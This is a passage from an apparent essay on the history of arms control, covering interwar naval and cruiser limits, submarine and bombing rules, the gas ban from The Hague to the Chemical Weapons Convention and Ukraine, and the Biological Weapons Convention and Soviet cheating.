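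Competition moved to cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected trade. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruiser numbers but failed to agree.

They succeeded in London in 1930. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the cruiser limits, which divided the class into heavy and light ships. The United States received 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 143,500 of light ones, while Britain, with an empire to patrol, received 146,800 and 192,200. Japan received 108,400 and 100,450, about 65 per cent of the American total and slightly more than its share of battleships. The parties also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and limited submarines to 2,000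 tons each, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Costlow takes the cruisers as evidence that arms control seldom ends competition and usually moves it elsewhere. The pattern is real, but a 10,000-ton cruiser cost much less than a 35,000-ton battleship. Coe and Vaynman find that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, even as they armed in other ways. A limit is still useful if it diverts money into a cheaper, weaker substitute. It is much less useful if the substitute turns out to be the better weapon, as the aircraft carrier eventually did.

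The parties also cheated. Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes* reports that Italy misstated the tonnage of its ships, Britain exploited a loophole, and France cited British conduct as its reason for building bigger ships. Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers were probably the worst breach of the tonnage limits, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018).

Most of this cheating was on tonnage, the limit that outsiders found hardest to check. The treaty measured a ship by its "standard displacement", its weight with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. As Naval Gazing points out, no ship was ever in that condition. A spy could count ships and estimate the size of their guns, but could not weigh a cruiser. The Admiralty accepted this because it expected to notice any large excess. It was mostly right, since states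 kept to the limits on the number of battleships even though some exceeded those on tonnage.

The usual criticism of the treaty seems unfair, even allowing for extensive cheating, as a Naval Gazing post (2019) argues. Legion Magazine had earlier called the treaty something of a farce, but political change did much more than cheating to end the limits. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and a faction around Admiral Katō Kanji, no ally of the minister who had negotiated it, wanted parity with the United States and Britain. The treaty would run beyond 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in time, then walked out of the conference meant to renew the limits.

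Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936 (text held by the National Library of New Zealand). It kept the 35,000-ton limit and reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches, but the new gun limit applied only if all five Washington powers, including Japan, agreed to it. Escalator clauses also let the parties exceed the limits if an outsider did so. Because the limits depended on all five powers, they could not last without one as important as Japan, and within three years Europe was at war.

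### Submarines

Britain had also hoped to abolish the submarine at Washington. It had the largest surface fleet and depended on imported food, and German submarines had come close to cutting off its supplies. France and others replied that the fault lay in how Germany had used submarines, not in the weapon. The conference therefore wrote rules on how submarines could be used.

The requirement to surface and give warning came from older law written for surface ships. Under that law, a warship could stop and search an enemy merchant ship, seize forbidden cargo and, in some circumstances, sink the ship once the crew were safe. A cruiser could comply easily, but a submarine lost its concealment when it surfaced, and a single gun or a ramming ship could destroy it. It also had no room for captured sailors and too few crew to sail a captured ship to port.

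Scharre and Lamberth describe how this worked out in the First World War. Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913, and Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, assured Parliament that they would not fight warships. But their captains had instructions that let them treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915, Germany responded to a British blockade by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

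That May, a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. After further American protests, Germany ordered its captains to spare passenger ships unless they gave warning and ensured the safety of those aboard. It kept up partial restraint, with lapses, until January 1917, when it gambled that unrestricted attacks would break the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April. Fear of American entry had probably restrained Germany more than the law had.

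The Washington rules repeated the old requirements and added that a submarine unable to meet them must let the merchant ship go. Watts reports that the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restraining submarines and 4,000 against. Delegates could see at once that the rules were impractical and that it was unclear which ships counted as merchant ships. France refused to ratify, and the rules never took effect.

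Britain again proposed abolishing submarines at London in 1930, this time with American support. Japan and others opposed this, so the conference fell back on the same rules. They were the only part of the London treaty with no expiry date, and in 1936 a separate protocol restated them and more states joined it. In September 1939, on the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed one could now radio a submarine's position to the nearest warship. Within weeks Germany had stopped applying the rules to ships that did so. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but it did not punish him for it.

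Sinkings soon became known and the public loathed the practice, so neither secrecy nor public indifference explains this failure. Watts cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who argued that the rules were meant to make submarines obsolete through humanitarian law after states had declined to abolish them. That seems right. Navies that had refused a ban had little reason, once at war, to obey rules that had nearly the same effect.

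Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. That rule would have been clearer and easier for a captain to follow. But it would have deprived Germany of its best means of starving Britain, so Germany probably would not have kept to it for long.

### Bombing from the air

States agreed to restrict bombing from the air before aircraft were much use as weapons. At The Hague in 1899, delegates agreed to ban the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much value, and the time limit reflected a belief that better, steerable ones would soon be available. Britain refused to ratify the ban. Lord Wolseley, one of its most senior soldiers, wanted the army to try dropping bombs from balloons because he thought better weapons could make up for a shortage of men.

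When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, governments had changed sides. France, Germany and Italy had made progress with aircraft and now opposed it. Britain, which had begun to worry that aircraft would threaten its control of the sea, supported it. Too few states ratified the renewal for it to matter. The conference did forbid attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns, but did not specify what counted as defended.

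Britain's change of mind complicates the claim that states will not limit a weapon they expect to be powerful. Britain wanted a ban because it took air power seriously. A state that benefits from existing military conditions has good reason to restrain any weapon that might upset them, especially one it expects to be powerful. Britain campaigned against the submarine for the same reason.

When a disruptive weapon has high expected value, states that stand to lose from it therefore want it restrained, while states that hope to gain from it refuse. Watts finds that powerful states rarely succeed in restraining such weapons, and the interwar record shows why. Britain could not abolish submarines without the agreement of France and Japan, for which they were a cheap way to counter a larger surface fleet. Battleships were different because the leading powers already had them and could offer Japan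 relief from a race it would lose in return for accepting a limit.

During the First World War, German airships and aeroplanes made 78 bombing raids on Britain and killed about 1,400 people. Far more people died in the trenches, but the raids left a deep impression. Between the wars, the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing cities would cause social order to collapse and force governments to sue for peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without any evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. These beliefs proved very wrong, but they led Britain both to seek limits on bombing and to invest heavily in long-range bombers in case it got none.

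A commission of lawyers set up by the Washington conference drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but no government adopted them. The rules prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks on military targets. Scharre and Lamberth explain that this distinction was difficult to apply because factories, railway stations and ports stood in the middle of cities, and bombs often missed. Under the rules, a pilot away from the front could not attack a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, he could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to its people.

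The last serious attempt came at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34. US President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing bombers, and Britain led efforts to prohibit bombing. A ban on the aircraft would have been much clearer than the 1923 rules, but civil aviation was an obstacle. Airliners could be converted into bombers, and the factories that made them could switch to military production, so a country with no bombers might still acquire an air force quickly.

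Inspections could have helped. The Allies had enforced the separation of civil and military aviation in defeated Germany, and Coe and Vaynman report that even the French, who were strict about German compliance, thought the system had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any new agreement. Britain refused because inspections would have revealed its military weakness, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security. The Admiralty warned that stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers worried in particular about what France would learn. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against Germany, and an inspection would have shown that it could do little to keep that promise.

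Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance to inspection for the failure of general disarmament. That was certainly one cause, but another was Germany's demand for military equality with its former enemies, which inspection could not have resolved. Germany left the conference in October 1933.

When war began in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians or undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences, so the 1907 rule did not apply. Poland could do little in return. Hitler initially forbade his air force to strike first against Britain, which could retaliate.

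That restraint wore away in stages. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain responded by bombing oil plants, railways and factories in German cities, but so inaccurately that it was in effect bombing the cities. After the stray German raid on London that August and the reprisals that followed, neither side tried to spare civilians. States did not formally agree on rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

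## Poison gas

The governments that bombed each other's cities in the Second World War hardly used gas in battle, although Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union had each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard agent. Their armies had used gas heavily in the First World War. A treaty against gas existed during both wars, so the law alone cannot explain the difference.

### The Hague declaration and the cylinders

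At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas, which no army then had. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald) reports that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that people had always called new weapons barbarous and armies had adopted them anyway (quoted in Watts). The ban applied only in wars between states that were party to it, and it stopped applying if any other state joined the fighting.

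Scharre and Lamberth describe how quickly armies got round the ban. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 shells of irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. Neither attack had any effect. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured 6,000 French troops, and others fled. The Germans were reluctant to advance into their own gas and failed to exploit the gap in the line.

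When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct, though Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos a few months later. Both sides were soon firing gas shells and no longer pretended to comply with the declaration.

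The ban was clear, but it covered only one method of delivery, and the drafters chose that method before anyone knew how armies would deliver gas. A pre-emptive ban, meaning one agreed before a weapon has been used in war, always risks missing the methods that armies later adopt.

By 1918 the armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and it killed few soldiers who had protective equipment.

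### The Geneva Protocol

Some soldiers wanted to keep gas after the war. General Amos Fries, who led the American Chemical Warfare Service, thought it as sporting as the machine gun. Price and Tannenwald argue that the supporters of gas accidentally helped to get it banned. Chemical companies wanted tariffs, and the American and British armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so their lobbyists greatly exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening predictions, and demand for a ban grew.

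At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding it only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Instead, Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete ban on its use. The other delegates went along because the ban seemed to repeat the Hague declaration and the peace treaty with Germany, and because it left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The ban was in the same treaty as the submarine rules. France did not ratify the treaty, so neither took effect. Diplomats reused the gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

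The Protocol forbids the use of gas and germ weapons in war, but it doesn't forbid states to make or store them, and it has no inspectors. Many parties reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use these weapons first. Some American senators objected even to this. David Reed complained that the Protocol would make soldiers stab and shoot people whom they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

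Italy had ratified it, but used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36. Some observers concluded that gas would be routine in the next European war.

### Low value, retaliation or taboo

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint that followed to what armies had learned about gas. In 1915 governments didn't know what gas could do and hoped it would break a stalemate. By 1939 they knew that it would change little on the battlefield and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. British planners expected explosives to work better than gas against Germans landing on the beaches, but they planned to use gas against ports the Germans captured, where dockworkers would have no protection.

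Richard Price argues that states refrained from using gas because a taboo had made it illegitimate to a degree that its usefulness could not explain. A taboo here is a stigma so settled that using the weapon stops being an ordinary military choice. Price and Tannenwald accept that governments feared retaliation, but ask why they feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs or submarines, which did not deter them. They answer that treaties and public argument had marked the use of gas as a threshold. Hostility to gas had also kept armies from adopting it as a standard weapon, so they were poorly prepared to use it in 1939.

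Several facts count against low military value as the reason for restraint in the Second World War. Military staffs often judged that gas would be useful. Germany had also developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything used in the First World War, so experience from that war could not have shown that they were worthless. Fear of retaliation explains German restraint better. But it does not easily explain why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific, where it would have been very effective against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels. Price and Tannenwald say there was no threat of retaliation there. That is slightly too strong, because Japan had gas and had used small amounts in China, but it could have done little to American forces in return.

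They also cite Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam as wars in which an army held back from gas against an enemy who could not retaliate in kind. Vietnam and Algeria are poor examples, because American troops pumped tear gas into Vietnamese tunnels and French troops used irritant gas against fighters in Algerian caves. The restraint covered only lethal agents such as mustard and sarin.

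A taboo does not easily explain the preparations for gas warfare. A government that regarded gas as unthinkable would not have stockpiled thousands of tons of it, as all the major powers did. Britain had plans to use it if invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan that never took place. These governments seem to have thought of gas as a last resort.

The taboo also has difficulty explaining the choice of victims. Italy used gas on Ethiopians and Japan used it on the Chinese, neither of whom could respond in kind. Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo grew out of an idea of how "civilised" nations fight each other, and so protected others less. Italy did claim that Ethiopia was unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. But the people whom Europeans called uncivilised were mostly the people without gas, so these cases fit both the taboo and fear of retaliation.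 The Pacific war fits neither explanation very well. Many Americans regarded the Japanese as savages, and Japan could not have retaliated effectively, yet the United States still did not use gas.

Fear of retaliation probably did the most to restrain the main armies in Europe. The taboo is needed to explain why gas remained rare in the many later wars where nobody could retaliate, and perhaps why retaliation with gas seemed worse than other kinds. The low military value of gas explains the least, since opinions about its value differed so much at the time.

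### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, forbids parties to develop, make, store, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so it ended their right to retaliate in kind. Each party must declare its stocks and weapons plants and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The Convention has 193 parties. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Price and Tannenwald note that Arab governments objected mainly to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones, and that few defended the use of gas.

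By 2023 the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, as Britain's representative Roper acknowledged in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*. They totalled more than 70,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. The owners had spent heavily to acquire these weapons, so the Convention required much more than the Protocol did. It probably helped that by then neither Russia nor the United States depended on gas, and both had nuclear weapons.

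The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because a simple list of forbidden chemicals would not have worked. Factories need many of the substances that can kill soldiers, and a chemist could design a new poison that was not on the list. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore legally keep a tonne of chlorine to treat water, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if it were put in a bomb.

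Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide where they look. The schedules group chemicals by their danger and their civilian use.

| | Civilian use | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Mustard agent, sarin, VX | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
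| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard agent | Plants above set thresholds must make declarations and admit inspectors |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Declarations and inspections, with higher thresholds |
| Unscheduled | Often very large | Chlorine | The ban on weapons still applies, but chlorine itself needs no routine declaration |

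The ban covers a poison whether or not it appears on the schedules. The schedules concentrate inspection on the chemicals where inspection reveals the most. This leaves a gap for the least-inspected chemicals, because a state can legally hold large amounts of a usable poison until it puts some in a weapon.

Whether tear gas is allowed also depends on its purpose. Police may use it to control a riot, but the Convention prohibits using riot control agents "as a method of warfare". Crowley, Dando and Jordt (2024) reminded the parties of this rule in *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict*. One reason for the rule is that soldiers under a gas attack cannot tell which gas it is, and might reply with something worse.

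Routine inspections cover only declared sites. To catch a hidden programme, any party can request a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory. The inspected party may not refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of all its members within 12 hours. Inspectors could therefore enter a missile factory or an intelligence headquarters, where they might learn much that is unrelated to chemical weapons.

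The Convention addresses this problem through managed access, which lets the inspected state negotiate how much the inspectors see. The state may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict which inspectors enter certain rooms. It can ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of searching them all. It can also insist that their instruments show only whether listed chemicals are present, a version of the information barrier Vaynman describes for warheads. If the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

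Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a practical attempt to reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. It suits chemicals because a sample can reveal a nerve agent without revealing what else a building is for. But the inspected state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site, which gives it time to remove evidence. No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a state determined to cheat.

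### Iraq and Syria

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Geneva Protocol before Iraq began using gas in their war of 1980–88. Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard agent, 140 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000 people. Scharre and Lamberth say that both sides used chemical weapons extensively, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker.

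Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. Even then, Price and Tannenwald note, its leaders said they supported the general rule against gas and claimed an exception for defending their homeland. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign of a stronger taboo, since Germany in 1915 had openly argued that gas was no worse than other weapons. The comparison is fair evidence of what governments felt able to say, but the taboo did little to protect Iranian soldiers. In March 1984 UN specialists confirmed that mustard agent and tabun had been used in Iran, but did not say who was responsible. A UN team first blamed Iraqi forces in March 1986. Western governments tightened controls on chemical exports, but no one imposed a serious penalty on Iraq.

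Syria's worst attack came in August 2013, when its forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The US government counted 1,429 dead, but other estimates are much lower. Price (2013) argued soon afterwards that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied using gas and foreign governments condemned it. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

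After Price wrote, Syria kept some of its programme hidden, and its helicopters dropped chlorine, which any state may possess. The OPCW's investigators found that one such attack, on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injured dozens of civilians. They also blamed the Assad government for the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people. *Use of Chemical Weapons in Douma, Syria* (Cleverly, Blinken and colleagues, 2023) endorsed that finding. Denials continued, but so did the attacks. A theory that counts every denial as support for the taboo needs other evidence that the taboo restrains anyone.

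Syria began to cooperate only after Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

### Ukraine

Russia is a party to the Convention and has destroyed its declared stocks, but Ukraine accuses it of using tear gas against Ukrainian troops. Ukraine's count of incidents had passed 10,000 by October 2025 and 12,500 by March 2026, and had reached about 14,000 by November. Troops needed medical attention in 3,000 of these incidents, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (2026).

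Gas attacks in Ukraine were not widespread in 2022. Ukraine's mission to the OPCW says in its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026) that they increased after Russia failed to win quickly, and that a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, made them easier from late 2023. Drones drop the grenades on dugouts to drive soldiers into the open, where conventional weapons can kill them. Unlike the cylinders used at Ypres, drones do not depend on the wind to deliver gas. Gas has some military value in this role, even against an army with masks, and the judgement that it is nearly useless may apply mainly to older delivery methods.

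The OPCW has confirmed the presence of the tear gas CS in Ukraine but has not itself established who used it. Its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) concerns a drone that crashed near a border guards' dugout at Mariivka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, on 28 February 2025. Two separate laboratories found CS in the two grenades beside the drone and in the soil and plants around them. The OPCW's team interviewed six people, checked the dates on videos and confirmed that nobody had tampered with the samples. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that an earlier report, which found CS in three incidents, did not say who was responsible either.

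The OPCW's Director-General told its Executive Council that staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Ukraine therefore carried out its own investigation with OPCW help and published the result on 17 November 2026. The investigation was the first to link CS tear gas to the Russian military, and it is based on one attack in September 2024 that a pro-Russian Telegram channel had shown on video. The OPCW said that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards but did not confirm Ukraine's conclusion. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Thirty-four countries and the European Union have demanded that Russia stop (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*).

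The accusations about chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, are less certain. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) reports that Russia has accused Ukraine of using it on two days in 2026. The OPCW's laboratory findings in these reports concern CS. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that its own forces use no riot control agents in the war.

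If denial suggests that the taboo is alive, open admission should suggest that it is weakening. The Russian government denies using chemical weapons, but Britain says that Russian forces have openly admitted it, according to Chemistry World. The soldiers may think that tear gas doesn't count as a chemical weapon. That would fit the American and French record in tunnels and caves, and it would mean the taboo is much weaker for milder agents, to which the Convention was meant to extend it.

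Russia, Syria and Iraq all used gas against people who could not or would not retaliate with it, and each had reason to expect that other states would not punish it severely. Most armies in that position have still not used lethal gas, so the ban restrains even states that face no threat of retaliation in kind. It seems to restrain them less when a war has stalled and the enemy is hard to dislodge. The ban also affects which gas they use, since Syria switched mostly to chlorine after 2013 and the confirmed agent in Ukraine is tear gas.

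The Convention makes this problem harder in one respect, because a state that obeys it can no longer threaten to retaliate with gas and must rely on other countries to punish an attacker. The threat of retaliation probably held back Germany and Britain in the Second World War. The clearest success for enforcement by other countries came in 2013, when Syria surrendered most of its stockpile under threat of American air strikes.

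## Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, and would destroy its stocks. No treaty required this, and no other government had promised anything in return. At the same time, Nixon decided to keep nerve gas for retaliation.

The biological programme drew public criticism during the Vietnam War, and in April 1969 the Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected the criticism to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading critic and former Harvard colleague of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use. Officials conducted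 the review in secret, so its declassified papers are good evidence of what they believed, although the officials also discussed publicity at length.

### What officials thought of the weapons

In October 1969, staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles at little cost. But nobody could reliably predict its effects or be confident of confining them, even within a large target area. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

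Delay was part of the problem. An army would not know an enemy had attacked it until people fell ill, and after striking back it would have to wait again for the enemy to fall ill. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, said at the president's meeting with the Council on 18 November that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes.

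The staff's comparison with nerve gas helps to explain why Nixon gave up one weapon and kept the other.

| | Lethal biological agents | Nerve gas |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Small | Large |
| Speed | Slow, after an incubation period | Very rapid |
| Protection for troops | Easier | Harder, because they need a mask and cumbersome clothing |
| Main use | Against whole populations | On the battlefield |
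| Decision in 1969 | Renounce and destroy | Keep for retaliation, with no first use |

Officials also worried that a disease could spread beyond its target. At a meeting on 30 October, recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was already using nuclear ones. Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that this depended on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered only that the population could be prepared. In public, Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of global epidemics.

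Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. They argued that a biological arsenal was a cheap deterrent, and that rebuilding it would take two or three years. Vannoy added that a strict nuclear arms agreement might leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match. But the Chiefs' chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told Nixon that they felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Laird thought that biological weapons did not deter anyone. Most of the others expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, which made a biological reply redundant.

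The United States was therefore giving up very little. Wheeler measured its stockpile in pounds, and agents and delivery systems cost about $7 million a year. The decision also looked easy to reverse. According to Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, in the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the country could quickly start making agents again if it continued research and kept a production plant ready.

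A superpower also had a reason to want biological weapons gone that concerned their spread. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire them before nuclear weapons, and everyone agreed that they could. The Council's staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents. A cheap weapon that can kill much of a city is worth more to a state without nuclear weapons than to one with thousands of them, so the United States stood to lose if the technology spread. But this worry was probably secondary in 1969. Officials spent little time on it at the meetings, and Kissinger left it out of the arguments he listed for Nixon.

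### Whether the weapons would have worked

American field trials suggested that biological weapons could kill or disable people on a large scale. Researchers in Utah blew a mist carrying Q fever, a disabling disease, over vaccinated volunteers. Others used harmless substitutes for germs, dropping light bulbs filled with them in the New York subway and spraying them from briefcases at Washington's National Airport. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency told the October meeting that American experiments had shown the weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against civilians.

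The tests even gave some support to the view that armies could control the weapons' effects. The interagency paper prepared for Nixon's meeting listed uncertain control as an argument against keeping lethal agents, but added in a footnote that, judging by the tests so far, control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack. The agents would still need large safety zones. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, was more doubtful and said there were few data for judging how well the weapons would work even against an island.

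Both views could be right, because trials with harmless substitutes can show how far a cloud travels and how many people breathe it in, but not how many would fall ill or whether they would infect others. How far a disease spreads also depends on the agent. Anthrax, which the United States had stockpiled, hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the reach of an anthrax attack would depend mainly on the wind, much as with gas. Smallpox and pneumonic plague pass between people and could return to the attacker's own country. Nixon's warning about global epidemics was accurate for diseases like these, but much less so for most of the agents his army had prepared.

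Biological weapons had low military value for the United States because they were slow and unreliable on a battlefield, and it already had nuclear weapons, which were better for destroying cities. This did not mean that biological weapons would fail. A government without nuclear weapons, or with different war plans, could conclude from the same test results that they were valuable.

### A convention without inspectors

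Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in the summer of 1969, and after Nixon's decision the United States could support it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins (poisons that living things produce) unless the type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose, such as medicine or protection against disease. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to spread germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

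This definition, like the later one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, covers agents that nobody has yet discovered. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules, routine inspections or inspectorate. Quantity is also a poorer guide in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a few cells into a large stock within days. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and the other permanent members each have a veto.

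American officials knew that compliance would be hard to verify. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to find out whether a country could produce biological weapons, and Edward Proctor of the CIA agreed. Kissinger added that it would be harder to tell whether a plant served offence or defence. The Joint Chiefs thought that defensive research required some offensive work, since scientists had to know what they were defending against. Nixon's order allowed such work, and the Convention does not mention research.

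The United States could accept a treaty it could not verify because it had already decided to disarm. At the October meeting, William Cargo of the State Department said that verification would matter less if the country limited itself to research, and his colleague Richard Pedersen said that it could then support the treaty for whatever it gained from others. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the Convention required almost nothing of the United States. That decision also helps explain how states reached an agreement in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. The United States did not need proof of Soviet compliance, because it was relying on its nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union complied.

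Nixon's order did not fully bind his own government. Wampler reports that the CIA violated it by keeping a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox. No foreign government had found the stock by 1975, when it came to light during a Senate committee's investigation of the agency.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention, ratified it, and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it placed much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Together with military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons and worked on antibiotic-resistant strains. The disguise was convincing partly because some of the institutes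 did carry out civilian research, and because the equipment used to grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

American intelligence had known very little even before the treaty. In 1969 Proctor said that the CIA had no information on Soviet plans for biological war. Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort, but he was not sure whether the chemist meant chemical or biological weapons.

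The first strong sign came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe it. Meselson, who had thought the explanation plausible, led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

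The secret came out mainly through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the network. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but disputes over access ended the arrangement within a few years, and Russia's main military laboratories remained closed.

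Wampler suggests that Soviet leaders were partly reacting to signs that the United States had never ended its programme. In 1964, for example, a retired head of the programme had said that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an attack on Western Europe. Such suspicion may well have mattered, since the Soviet Union could not inspect American laboratories either. The CIA's hidden stock cannot have prompted the expansion, because it became public only after Biopreparat had begun work.

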